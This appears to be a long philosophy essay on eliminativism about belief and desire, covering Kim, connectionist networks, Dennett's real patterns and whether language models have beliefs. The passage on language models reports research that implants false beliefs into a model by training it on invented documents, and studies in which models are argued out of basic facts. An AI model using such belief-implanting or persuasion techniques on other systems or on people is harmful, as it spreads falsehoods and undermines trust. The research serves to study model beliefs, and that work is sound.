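James Woodward starts from what experimenters do. Roughly, one thing causes another if we could change the second by intervening on the first. If someone showed Ruth that the candidate had faked a reference, she would no longer want to hire him and would keep her hand down. But if slightly different cells had realised the same desire, she would still have voted the same way. So to change her vote, we need to change her desire, and it doesn't much matter which cells realise it.

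Nobody can change Ruth's desire while leaving her brain exactly as it was, so a defender of Kim might object that no experiment can show that the desire makes a difference of its own. But experimenters hold other factors fixed to rule out rival causes. If Ruth's brain state realises her desire, it is not a rival, and holding it fixed would make it impossible to test the desire at all.

Woodward's account of causation is controversial, and someone who thinks causes produce their effects through physical contact or energy transfer may object that it counts too many things as causes. But rejecting it might not save the exclusion argument. In *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation*, Raatikainen (2018) compared the argument with different theories of causation and concluded that its premises don't fit well with any systematic one.

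### A network that knows about dogs and fish

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) offered an argument that, unlike Kim's, depends on empirical facts about how people store what they know. They argued that folk psychology is committed to "propositional modularity", the view that beliefs are separate states, each with a content and each able to cause other beliefs and eventually behaviour.

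Their evidence came from how people ordinarily talk. We can say that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys were in the refrigerator. We can also say that Alice wanted both to talk to her research assistant and to send some e-mail, but went to her office only to talk to the assistant. Both remarks make sense only if people can have, lose or act on one attitude independently of the others.

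Many psychological models of memory work this way. They resemble a card index, where you can remove the card about cats' paws and leave the others in place. Ramsey and colleagues built a very different model, a small connectionist network of simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections of different strengths, or weights.

Network A had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each input encoded a simple sentence, such as "Dogs have fur", using eight digits for the animal and eight for the feature. An output near 1 meant "true", and an output near 0 meant "false". A standard learning procedure adjusted the weights until the network gave more than 0.9 for each of ten true sentences and less than 0.1 for each of six false ones. The network then gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", two sentences it had not been trained on.

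If each unit is connected to every unit in the next layer, the network stores everything it has learned in 73 numbers: 68 weights and 5 biases that each raise or lower one unit's activity. No single number stores the fact that dogs have fur, and many of the numbers contribute to every answer. Adjusting one to change the network's answers about dogs may therefore also change its answers about cats and fish. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information about dogs' fur played a part in a particular answer.

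A second network, Network B, was trained on the same sentences as Network A plus "Fish have eggs". If the sentences were stored in a card index, we could find the new card. Network B differed from Network A in many places, but none of the differences was the new information. Many other networks could also store the fact that dogs have fur without sharing any feature we could describe in terms of weights and units. If human memory is like this, people who believe that dogs have fur may not form a psychological kind.

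The conclusion is conditional, because Ramsey and colleagues didn't claim that human memory works like Network A. They admitted that their networks were toy models. A person can learn where the keys are from a single remark, while Network A would need retraining. They also noted that someone who is certain that people have beliefs could reverse the argument and conclude that human memory must work differently.

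Ramsey and colleagues added the condition that the network must model memory itself, not the machinery that implements it. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet a user can still delete that sentence without changing the rest. If networks in the brain implement a store of separate beliefs in a similar way, the network description doesn't compete with the description in terms of beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding a hidden code for separate beliefs in networks like theirs would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to critics to find one.

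Some critics proposed that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activity in the hidden units when the network receives that sentence. But people go on believing that dogs have fur while thinking about something else, whereas the network has only one pattern of activity at a time. Perhaps the belief is instead the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that dispositions last, but objected that the network's dispositions are not separate from one another. The same weights underlie all of them, so we can't say that one was at work on a given occasion and another was not.

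### The train and the hotel

To show why it matters that beliefs are separate, Ramsey and colleagues described a case involving Inspector Clouseau. The butler says that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. He infers that the butler is lying.

Either belief would have been enough. Clouseau may have used only his belief about the train, only his belief about the hotel, or both. We ordinarily treat these as different possibilities and assume that usually one of them happened. If Clouseau's memory worked like Network A, nothing would make one of them true.

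Andy Clark replied that we can identify which belief caused an action without finding a separate state for it. We only need to ask what would have happened if Clouseau hadn't had that belief. In Clark's example, someone sees a car crash and dials 999. They wouldn't have called if they hadn't believed there had been a crash, but they would have called whether or not they believed that cats have fur. So the belief about the crash was a cause of the call and the belief about cats was not, however thoroughly the two are mixed together in memory.

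Stich answered with the Clouseau case. Suppose Clouseau reasoned only from his belief about the train. If he hadn't known about the train, he might well have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion. By Clark's test, the belief about the train was not a cause, although we supposed it was. Stich added that such cases are common, because people often have several reasons for the same conclusion.

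Stich is right that Clark's test is too simple, but it is also too simple for firing squads. If one of two gunmen had held his fire, the victim would still have died, yet his bullet was a cause of death. With a firing squad, we can trace the bullets instead. Network A has nothing separate to trace, so Clark would need either a better test or a way to do without a definite answer.

We might manage without a fact about which of two reasons moved someone. People do ask which it was, but they also accept answers like "a bit of both" and "I couldn't tell you". If psychologists found that there was often no such fact, we would have to revise an assumption about belief. In the scoring of ten platitudes, the claim that people can lose one belief and keep the rest was worth one point out of fourteen. Under Posłajko's stricter test, the outcome depends on whether each belief has to cause actions separately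 or whether it is enough that a state carrying many contents at once causes them.

John Heil and Daniel Dennett deny that folk psychology ever required separate inner states. Bogdan (2015) agrees that common sense is not committed to any particular architecture of the mind, and describes it as a practice of gathering, using and sharing information about other people. Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, compares beliefs with tables and chairs, which exist even though they have no place in quantum physics.

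But people do talk as if beliefs were separate, as they do about Henry and Alice. Heil and Dennett have to treat this talk as a convenient way of describing a whole person, not as a claim about what is inside. Representationalists can't do that, so, as with the alien Rudolfo, they would have a serious problem if human memory turned out to resemble Network A.

### What a complete description can miss

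Even where two explanations compete, the non-mental one justifies giving up belief and desire only if it is better. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives reasons to doubt that a complete account of Ruth's brain would be better than a remark about what she wants.

One example comes from the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It is played on a grid of squares that are either on or off. At each step, a square with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a square with exactly two stays as it is, and every other square goes off. This little world has no other laws of physics. But anyone who watches it soon notices "gliders", shapes of five squares that move diagonally across the grid, and "eaters" that can swallow them.

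In principle, someone could build a computer from such shapes, using perhaps ten trillion squares, and program it to play chess against itself. An observer who knew only the rule could predict everything that happened, but would have to work through all those squares for hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who realised that the computer was playing chess could try to predict its next move just by looking for a good one.

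The chess player's prediction is riskier, because the program may play badly or stray shapes may drift in and break it. But it also applies to more than one arrangement. Very different grids could produce the same move for the same reason, and an observer who calculated each one square by square would not see what they had in common. Similarly, we know that people will duck if someone throws a brick at them. We couldn't work this out in practice by following light from the brick to the eye and signals from the eye to the muscles, and if we managed it once, we would have to start again for the next person.

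For Dennett, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Suppose a picture has 900 dots in ten rows of ninety, and each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but sending the rule takes far fewer. If nine dots are misprinted, we can add a list of the exceptions at about ten bits each, or 90 bits in all. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, even the most efficient code needs about 730 bits on average to record the errors, plus the rule, and once half are wrong there is no saving.

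By this standard, the patterns that people describe in terms of belief and desire are as real as any. Churchland accepts that folk psychology is a powerful way of predicting what people do, but expects neuroscientists to find a pattern that is clearly superior. Dennett allows that they might. Neuroscientists could certainly explain some of what folk psychologists treat as noise, but that alone wouldn't make their pattern clearly superior. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics for bridges, even though Einstein's is more accurate, because the small gain in accuracy isn't worth the extra work. Churchland needs a description of people that is accurate enough to be worth the extra work of using it.

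### Real or merely useful?

A description can be indispensable without being true. Dennett argues that folk psychology differs from astrology because nobody has become rich by betting on the patterns astrologers claim to find in people's lives. He also argues that patterns of belief have causal effects. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw more people in New York than in Tokyo. We can explain the difference by what passers-by come to believe, and we would learn much less by varying the sign's colour or typeface. This is close to Woodward's idea of a cause as something we can change to change something else.

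Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, argues that people learn about their surroundings by extracting real patterns from what they perceive. If we learn about one another in this way, there is an explanatory connection between our attributions of belief and the facts. A debunking argument has to deny that connection, so this is also a reply to anyone who says that we attribute beliefs only because of some quirk in how we think.

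A theory can make correct predictions and still be wrong about the cause. Chemists who believed in phlogiston could correctly predict that a candle would go out in a closed jar, but they explained this by saying that the air could absorb only so much phlogiston, which doesn't exist. An eliminativist can likewise say that people behave as folk psychology predicts, but not because they have beliefs.

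Dennett's best answer is that phlogiston was supposed to be a substance, whereas having a belief is just fitting the pattern. He accepts some strange consequences of this. Suppose Brown and Jones each interpret Ella, and both predict her behaviour well over many years but disagree about some things. Brown expects her to kill herself, and Jones does not. If she does, Jones can count it as one of the errors any interpreter has to expect, just as Brown did when Ella ordered steak instead of lobster. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them had described her real beliefs.

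Many people will find that hard to accept, and it is a good reason to hope that something in Ella's head would settle the question. Fodor thought there had to be such a thing, and that beliefs would not be real unless the pattern we see in behaviour also appeared, more clearly, in the structures of the brain.

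## Debunking belief and desire in language models

Nobody can yet check whether something in a person's head determines what they believe, but researchers with access to a large language model can read and change every number inside it. A language model is a network, much larger than Network A, that calculates which word is likely to come next in a text. Developers train it first to predict text, much of it from the internet, and then to give answers that people rate highly. The resulting chatbots give advice and solve problems, and many users say that they know or want things.

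Grzankowski and colleagues use "inflationist" for anyone who accepts at least some of these attributions and "deflationist" for anyone who rejects them all. They begin with an argument from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. If you had written to a pen-pal all your life, you wouldn't need to meet them to conclude that they had a mind, and it would be arbitrary to withdraw that conclusion just because the pen-pal turned out to be a machine. So a coherent conversation is some evidence of a mind, and deflationists need a reason to discount it.

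### Failures on altered tasks

A tutor whose student does well in arithmetic tests will assume that the student understands arithmetic. If the student then does no better than chance in another teacher's tests, the tutor will start to wonder about cheating or memorised answers. Grzankowski and colleagues call this way of arguing the robustness strategy. Applied to a language model and some mental capacity, it goes like this:

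1. If the model has the capacity, it should do well on every type of task for which the capacity is enough.
2. The model fails a task of this type.
3. So we should be less confident that the model has the capacity, because the capacity is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

The best-known examples date from 2023 and 2024. Models then could solve standard false-belief puzzles, in which someone puts an object away and leaves, someone else moves it, and the question is where the first person will look, but small changes to the puzzles often made them fail. The models also miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry".

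A model can have a capacity and still fail for an unrelated reason, just as a tired person who knows the rules of grammar may garble a sentence. Linguists call this a gap between competence and performance. For example, language models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry", but they typically receive the word in a few chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. Their mistake therefore had more to do with the form of the input than with an inability to count.

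People also make systematic mistakes. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know that it was Noah's Ark. Models made a similar mistake with an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash that injures his son, and the surgeon refuses to operate, saying "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024 models still gave this answer to a version in which the mother died in the crash. Psychologists don't conclude from the Moses question that people can't reason, because they have plenty of other evidence that people can. The same defence works for models only if their successes are good evidence that they can reason.

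Those successes may come from memory, because the test questions may have been in the model's training data. Developers rarely publish that data, so testers write new questions. But changing the names in a false-belief puzzle hardly makes it new, and researchers haven't agreed on how different a question must be to count as new. People also do better on problems in a familiar form.

Testers must also decide what counts as having the capacity. People usually feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against their beliefs. If that discomfort is part of what belief is, a system that never feels it has no beliefs, however well it reasons. On Dennett's much looser account, a system could have beliefs without feeling it.

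Failures can still be evidence against a capacity, and Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a catastrophic pattern of errors would count strongly against one. To find out whether there is such a pattern, we need to look at how newer models do across many tasks.

### How consistent newer models are

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the evidence, reports that models now match people on fixed tests of reasoning about other minds, but that the link between what models represent about beliefs and how they plan actions is brittle.

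Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran the most direct test of whether a model's answers fit together. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher result. For each case, the model answered sixteen separate questions, three about how likely something was and thirteen that required a decision.

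If a model has a degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease, that one number should predict its answers to all sixteen questions. In one question, for example, the model is instructed to act if the probability is above one in three. In another, it can take a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. If the probability is *p*, the expected gain is 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, which is positive only when *p* is above one in three. A model whose goal is to maximise its points should therefore give the same answer to both questions.

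Smolin and Wilder estimated the number from a model's answers to some questions and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions stayed accurate when the researchers fitted their method to two areas and tested it on the third. Weaker models were less predictable, and many of them needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision. This difference had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models whose decisions the researchers compared in detail.

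*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) found that belief consistency did not improve with model size alone, but did improve with further training on computer code and mathematics.

For an interpretationist, Smolin and Wilder's results are good evidence that the best models have beliefs, at least about the matters tested. But a spreadsheet that calculated each patient's risk and applied the right threshold would also give perfectly consistent answers, and few people think spreadsheets have beliefs. An interpretationist can reply that the spreadsheet couldn't play Werewolf. This is a real difference in breadth, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks belief requires a particular kind of inner state.

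Even a model that answers separate questions consistently may change its answers within a conversation. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of five basic facts, including that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. Some of their messages appealed to friendship and trust, while others argued that a model can't really know anything because it has only its training data to go on.

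The older models generally gave way within three to eight turns. Some newer ones resisted the appeals to friendship, but the researchers eventually found an argument that worked on each of them, usually by getting the model to concede something general about its own lack of knowledge.

The standard for giving way was loose, since a model met it at a particular turn if it at least suspended judgement in any one of five runs. The researchers also didn't put people through the same conversations. Even so, it is odd for anything that believes that 2 + 2 = 4 to give up that belief because it can't answer a sceptic.

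But people easily give up many ordinary beliefs, such as the belief that a friend still lives in Germany, and these are still beliefs while people hold them. Sokol and colleagues don't claim that models have no beliefs. Their results are evidence that these particular facts aren't protected in a model the way they are thought to be in people. The results also don't settle whether a model that typed "The Earth is flat" had changed its view or was just going along with the user, as someone might to end an argument.

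### Explaining the behaviour away

Even if it doesn't matter that a pen-pal is a machine, it could matter how the machine came to write its letters, just as Nysha stopped trusting her book about butterflies when she found out how its author had written it. Grzankowski and colleagues call arguments that appeal to causes in this way etiological. A deflationist can appeal either to how developers trained a model or to how it works now, and can conclude either that a mental state is superfluous, because we can explain the behaviour without it, or that the model couldn't have such a state at all. Combining these options gives four forms of argument.

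Chatbots sometimes describe feelings. Their training data is full of people describing feelings, so we can explain the descriptions without supposing that chatbots feel anything. Grzankowski and colleagues think this argument may well succeed, but they are less convinced by the parallel argument about reasoning. To predict the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model has to complete a logical inference. Knowing that developers trained it to predict words isn't enough to determine whether it learned to reason in order to do so.

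A deflationist may instead appeal to mechanism, arguing that a model that seems to assert something is only predicting the next word, so we needn't suppose that it believes anything. Of the four examples Grzankowski and colleagues give, only this one is about belief. They reply that the two explanations may be compatible, as explanations of Ruth's vote by her neurons and by her wishes may be. They add that "it predicts the next word" would apply equally well to anything a model wrote, so it doesn't help us predict what the model will write next. If we suppose that a model understands false beliefs, however, we can predict that it will solve new puzzles about them.

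Other deflationists argue that models lack the kind of history that mental states require. The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues argued in 2021 that a model's text has no communicative intent because training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. They concluded that coherent text is not evidence that a model understands language. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model might learn to represent what readers think and want, especially when developers train it on people's ratings. Bender's argument requires showing that this never happens, which is hard.

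The last form rules out a mental state because of how the model works. In a game, a model might avoid moves that its instructions describe as painful, but its outputs come from multiplying matrices. If only a creature with a body can feel pain, this avoidance is no evidence of pain. The weak point is the claim that pain requires a body, which cognitive scientists still dispute.

These replies work against the slogan "it only predicts the next word", but they would not work against a more specific explanation. Suppose researchers discovered that a model answered every question by finding a nearly identical one in its training data. We could then predict that it would fail on unfamiliar questions, and if it did, we would not need to suppose that it believed its answers. A deflationist would therefore have to look inside the model to learn how it produces answers, and also show that it fails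 as expected.

### Looking for beliefs inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for deciding whether something inside a model is enough like a belief. They consider behaviour a poor guide by itself, partly because a model can't spend the winnings from a bet. All four standards are matters of degree:

- Accuracy: on subjects where we would expect the model to be right, the representation mostly marks true claims as true and false ones as false.
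- Coherence: the representation respects logic and doesn't change when someone rephrases a sentence.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, when producing text.

Researchers usually look for such representations with a probe, a small separate program that predicts from a model's internal activity whether the model treats a sentence as true. In 2023 one team built probes that were right more than 80% of the time on common facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would give. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but wasn't truth.

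Newer probes do better than earlier ones. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four standards and found high accuracy in large models. Shifting a model's activity in the direction that the probe associated with truth or falsehood reliably changed the model's behaviour, as the standard of use requires. Coherence was only moderate, but training probes on varied material produced a direction that was consistent across subjects.

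Evidence that a model uses an internal state is important because a probe might detect something that plays no part in what the model does. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) also found that an internal direction associated with belief influenced whether a model retracted its wrong answers. But Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, consider attempts to match internal states to beliefs and desires too fragile, and would start from behaviour instead.

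Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, combined the two approaches by giving a model false beliefs and testing how deep they went. They implanted 24 falsehoods, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers tried stating the falsehood in the model's instructions, editing the parts of the network linked to it, and training the model further on 40,000 invented documents that treated it as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

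A model that had only learned to repeat a sentence about cakes would not be expected to use it elsewhere, so the researchers gave the model tasks such as writing a program to run a smart oven or estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. They also told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. In another test, they had a second model argue with it for four turns.

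The model that had only read the falsehood in its instructions used it in these tasks but often dropped it when challenged. After training on the documents, the model usually used the falsehood and kept to it when challenged, sometimes trying to persuade its opponent. Blatant falsehoods were the exception. Like Martin, a model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law fits neither simple description, because it used that law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

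The internal evidence was mixed too. Ordinary probes classed most of the falsehoods implanted by documents as true. The researchers then put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model and trained probes to detect the false ones. These probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues point out that a detectable difference need not mean disbelief. For example, the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary text, and the probes may have detected that.

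None of these experiments shows that a model stores each belief separately. A probe reads a temporary pattern of activity, which Ramsey, Stich and Garon already did not count as a lasting belief. Direct editing came closest to changing a single stored item, but it worked badly, often installing one aspect of a falsehood without the rest. Representationalists who require separately stored beliefs therefore have less evidence that models have beliefs than those who require only an inner state that marks a sentence as true and guides what the model writes.

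### The sceptic's best case

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that because developers train models to predict tokens, or chunks of text, any beliefs the models have are about which tokens go with which. A New Yorker who is asked about Jackson Heights and NYU understands the question because she believes that Jackson Heights is a neighbourhood in Queens and NYU is a university. She answers because she wants to tell the truth. A model turns the same question into lists of numbers and draws on stored information about sequences of such lists, so its processing doesn't seem to involve Queens or the university.

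The philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang draw a broader conclusion from a similar premise. They call a thinker rational if its premises usually support its conclusions, and hold that anything that thinks is rational. If a model's premises are only about words, they don't support conclusions about the world. They conclude that models are not rational and therefore do not think. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) questions whether a thinker has to be rational, since models might think badly.

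A sceptic can accept all the experimental results. To predict what well-informed people write, a system would need to track which sentences they accept. It would give consistent answers about kidney disease because well-informed writers do. A probe would find a difference between true and false sentences, since well-informed people mostly accept true ones, and interfering with that difference would change what the system wrote. Training it on thousands of documents about hot ovens would change its predictions of what people write about baking.

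The sceptic can also explain the flat-Earth conversations, in which GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat and then described ships that recede without dipping below the horizon. A believer might write that, but a novelist might also write it without believing it. Smolin and Wilder themselves say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

Herrmann and Levinstein have a good reply to the argument from training. Evolution favoured people for leaving more descendants, not for having true beliefs, but keeping track of the truth helped them leave more descendants. Likewise, a model might track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

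That answers the claim that training rules out beliefs, but it doesn't show that a model tracks what is true rather than just what informed people accept. The difference matters because, as *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues, not every representation is a belief, and a belief is defective if it is false. A record of what informed people accept would contain no error as long as it matched their opinions, even if they were all wrong. Experimenters find it hard to tell whether a model tracks truth or informed opinion because they need test sentences whose truth is settled, and informed people accept nearly all of those.

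So the sceptic has a serious undercutting defeater for much of the evidence, because the rival explanation predicts most of the same results. But this defeater gives us no positive reason to think that models lack beliefs.

### From machines to people

If the sceptics went further and proved that no language model believes anything, would that be a reason to stop saying that Ruth has beliefs?

Grzankowski and colleagues defend a view they call modest inflationism, on which people's readiness to attribute beliefs and desires to language models is evidence about what the words "belief" and "desire" mean. Scientists who want to know what kind of thing a plant is have good reason to choose a kind that includes most of what people call plants. Similarly, theorists of belief should look for a kind that includes the models to which people attribute beliefs. If debunking succeeded completely, no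 such kind would be available, and they say "eliminativism about the folk concept" might then be warranted.

To get from there to elimination, we would need a stronger premise:

> A correct account of belief must cover people's widespread attributions of belief to language models.

If that is true and models have no beliefs, there can be no correct account of belief, and the concept applies to nothing. Undercutting wouldn't be enough for this argument, since it would leave open whether models have beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues don't defend the premise in this form. They say that departing from common attributions counts against a theory, but that the theory can make up for this by explaining why people were mistaken.

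It would be easy to explain why people attribute beliefs and desires to language models even if the models had none. Until recently, only people could hold a fluent conversation on almost any subject, so anyone who inferred a mind from such a conversation was right. Chatbots made that inference unreliable, but people still make it. Some people made the same mistake in the 1960s about ELIZA, a very simple chatbot, but that gave no one a reason to stop attributing beliefs to other people.

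Grzankowski and colleagues also mention that kelp turned out not to be a plant. Botanists restricted the concept of a plant rather than concluding that there are no plants, just as people had stopped attributing anger to the wind but not to each other. We could likewise restrict the concept of belief so that it excludes machines but still applies to Ruth. Herrmann and Levinstein can naturally be read the same way. They think that attributing beliefs to models would be much less helpful if nothing in a model met their standards, but they don't suggest that people should stop attributing beliefs to each other.

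The premise that a concept survives only if common attributions of it are right would also put the concept of consciousness at risk. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports a representative survey in which most Americans attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT. But Grzankowski and colleagues urge caution about machine consciousness, because consciousness may require much more than belief does. If it does, how common an attribution is can't determine whether a theory has to accept it.

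Most of the facts that count against belief and desire in language models are specific to models, such as their training on text, their lack of a body and their failures under pressure. Ruth learned to talk by dealing with other people, and she acts on what she says. A deflationist could argue more generally that a model's outputs are "just" the result of a physical mechanism. This argument does apply to Ruth, whose words are the result of neurons, but it doesn't show that the physical explanation competes with the one that cites beliefs and desires.

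Successfully debunking belief and desire in language models might still weaken one sort of evidence that people have them. If something without beliefs can produce fluent text, then fluent text from a stranger online is weaker evidence of belief than it used to be. This doesn't affect our evidence about Anna, which comes from her getting up and going to the door.

One difficulty with restriction is deciding where to draw the line. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) observes that many strict definitions of belief exclude beliefs that people really hold. If we required beliefs to be consistent, Martin might have no belief about equality, and if we required them to survive a long argument, impressionable people would have very few. Anyone who wants to exclude machines needs a condition that people like Martin can meet.

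### A leaner sort of belief

Grzankowski and colleagues would rather say that models may have beliefs of a minimal kind. On Fodor's account, to believe something is to have an inner state that represents it and has the causes and effects we expect of a belief. They call such a state an F-belief. They leave open whether Fodor was right about people, whose beliefs may also involve self-awareness or emotion. They think that even if he was wrong, he described a real and simple kind of mental state, and that a model with such states can have beliefs in that sense.

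Grzankowski and colleagues hold that F-belief is a kind that exists whether or not anyone has defined it. This answers the objection that they have made their claim true by definition, as someone could do by defining "belief" so that a doorbell has some. They still have to show that F-belief is such a kind. One way would be to show that what psychologists learn about F-beliefs in people often holds for F-beliefs in machines too.

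The same argument could apply to desire. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses language agents, systems that use a language model to act on goals and plans written in ordinary language. It concludes that these agents have beliefs and desires in Fodor's sense, since their designers made the written goals work as folk psychology says desires do. It concedes that the agents may have neither on theories that tie belief to the specific workings of human psychology.

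Whether accepting F-belief means revising the concept of belief depends on what ordinary belief requires. If Fodor was right about people, F-belief is ordinary belief, and we would be applying an unchanged concept to something new. If ordinary belief requires more, calling F-beliefs "beliefs" without qualification would revise the concept by dropping a requirement. We could avoid this by always saying "F-belief", but then a modest inflationist could agree with a deflationist that no machine has beliefs in the ordinary sense. They would disagree only about whether machines have something simpler that also deserves to be called mental.

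F-belief looks close to the states that satisfy Posłajko's two conditions, that a state have content and that it help to cause actions. But Fodor's account also requires the state to play the usual role of a belief, and a record of what informed people accept might have content and guide a model's words without playing that role. The lean account therefore doesn't avoid the sceptic's challenge. To show that a model has an F-belief that cakes bake at 450°F, researchers would have to show that the model treats this as a fact about cakes, and not just as something people write about them.

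## Whether belief talk could be given up

Eliminativists want us to stop saying that anyone has beliefs, even that eliminativists believe their own theory. This goes further than finding that language models have no beliefs, which would still let us say that people have them. Many philosophers think that nobody could coherently stop attributing beliefs altogether. If they are right, no discovery about the brain could justify giving up the concept. Others think that people could do without it in principle but would lose too much. This second objection is weaker than it sounds, because a concept can be very useful and still apply to nothing.

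### Does eliminativism refute itself?

C. D. Broad rejected his early version of eliminativism because it seemed to contradict itself. If people are wrong to think that there are mental states, they have misjudged something, and a misjudgement is a mental state. Devitt (1990), in *Transcendentalism About Content*, sets out the usual form of this objection roughly as follows:

1. An eliminativist says, and means it, that nobody has beliefs.
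2. This eliminativist must therefore believe that nobody has them.
3. That is itself a belief, so somebody has at least one.
4. Eliminativism is therefore incoherent.

The sentence "There are no beliefs" doesn't contradict itself. Neither does "Nobody is speaking", which is often true, although saying it aloud makes it false. So the objection must be that asserting eliminativism refutes it, and that claim depends on the second step.

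Liars assert things they don't believe, so the objector has to specify that the eliminativist is sincere. The idea that being sincere means saying what you believe comes from folk psychology, which eliminativists reject. They would say that some other state, which neuroscientists have yet to describe, distinguishes sincere speakers from liars. Devitt concludes that the objection assumes what it sets out to prove.

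Churchland made the same point in 1981 with an imaginary defender of vital spirit, the substance that supposedly made things alive. The vitalist argues that anyone who denies vital spirit exists must have none, and so must be dead and unable to deny anything. The vitalist has simply assumed that only vital spirit could keep a person alive.

This comparison makes eliminativism look slightly stronger than it is. Biologists can now explain in detail how people stay alive without vital spirit, but nobody can explain in comparable detail how people make sincere statements without beliefs. Devitt says that eliminativists need both a very strong argument against folk psychology and another way to describe, explain and predict what people think and say. In 1990 he thought that none of them had come close to providing either. He took this as a reason to think eliminativism implausible, but not incoherent.

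He also rejects the complaint that eliminativists must regard all speech, including their own, as gibberish. Talking is different from having a theory of talking, so people can go on talking while they look for a better theory.

### Boghossian's argument

Paul Boghossian published a more sophisticated version of the objection in 1990. Eliminativists often argue that nothing in the brain could have content, since it is hard to see how a pattern of firing cells could be about Paris. But it is just as hard to see how marks on paper could be. Rosenberg (2022) explains in *How to be an Eliminativist* that philosophers usually trace the meaning of the marks to the thoughts of their writers. If the thoughts have no content, the marks seem to have none either.

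Boghossian held that for a thought or sentence to have content is just for it to have a truth condition, a way the world has to be for it to be true. The eliminativist would then have to say that no sentence has a truth condition. In *Content and Justification*, a review of Boghossian's collected papers, Littlejohn (2009) describes the resulting dilemma. The eliminativist can say that the sentence "'Snow is white' has a truth condition" is false, or that, like "Hooray!", it doesn't state a fact.

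If the sentence is false, it has a truth condition, because a sentence can be false only if there is some way the world would have to be for it to be true. That contradicts the claim that no sentence has a truth condition.

If the sentence states no fact, we need to know what the eliminativist means by "true". On a deflationary theory, calling a sentence true is only a way of asserting it, and every meaningful sentence then has a truth condition, including the one in question. On a robust theory, truth is a real property, and it is a matter of fact which sentences have it, so sentences about truth conditions seem to state facts.

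In *Transcending Transcendentalism*, Devitt and Rey (1991) reply that an eliminativist can use the deflationary notion of truth to deny that the robust one applies to anything. The deflationary notion is useful even to someone with no theory of meaning. In one of Devitt's examples, a person who has forgotten what Goldbach's conjecture says can still agree with it by calling it true. In the deflationary sense, to call "'Snow is white' has a robust truth condition" false is just to say that "Snow is white" has no robust truth condition. This involves no contradiction, and Boghossian conceded that his original argument had not ruled it out.

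He then argued that such an eliminativist must also accept that no sentence is robustly true or false, and that this is incoherent too. Devitt and Rey agree that the eliminativist must accept this, but they see nothing wrong with it. The eliminativist can say that no sentence is robustly true, just as an atheist can use the word "divine" to say that nothing is divine. And a sentence that isn't robustly true need not be robustly false, just as a brick is neither true nor false.

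Boghossian also said that anyone committed to both notions of truth would merely be punning on the word. But the eliminativist is committed to only one of them and says that the other applies to nothing. *Trascendentalismo, contenido semántico y verdad* likewise finds no contradiction in applying the notion of truth to sentences while denying that contents exist.

The charge of incoherence therefore seems to fail. Devitt and Rey suspect that eliminativism is false, but they think that whether anyone has thoughts with content is a substantial question about the world, which philosophers can't settle without evidence.

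### Justification without beliefs

Epistemologists usually treat justification as a property of beliefs. If there are no beliefs, nobody is justified in believing eliminativism, however good the evidence. It is then unclear what it could mean to be justified in dropping the concept.

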